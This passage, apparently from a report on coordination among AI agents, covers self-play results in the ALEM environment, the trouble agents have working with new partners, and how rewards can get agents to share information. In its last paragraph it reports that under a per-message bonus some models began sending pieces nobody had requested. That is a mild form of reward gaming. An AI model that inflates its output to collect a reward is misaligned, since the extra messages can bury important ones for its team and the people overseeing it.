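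ALEM reports results for small neural networks that learned entirely by playing together. On joint tasks in the hardest setting, the best networks scored 5.6% after 100 million steps and 17.6% after a billion. The extra practice brought them level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training in ALEM. But the networks never completed a joint construction task, which involves collecting materials, making tools and meeting at a site. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for those tasks, perhaps because it already knew enough to plan the whole sequence.

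An agent that coordinates well with its training partners may not do so with new ones, as happened with self-play agents in Hanabi. Developers would therefore need to test a trained agent with new partners, and with its messages removed or swapped.

Training can provide conventions before a job starts, and it can make an agent more likely to ask a question or pass on a fact. But an agent can't learn from training what its partner will see during the job. To get that information shared, developers have to reward useful reports, which is difficult to do well. When Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, but some models also began sending pieces that nobody had requested. This did no harm in a game where messages carried no penalty, but in a large team it could make important messages harder to find.
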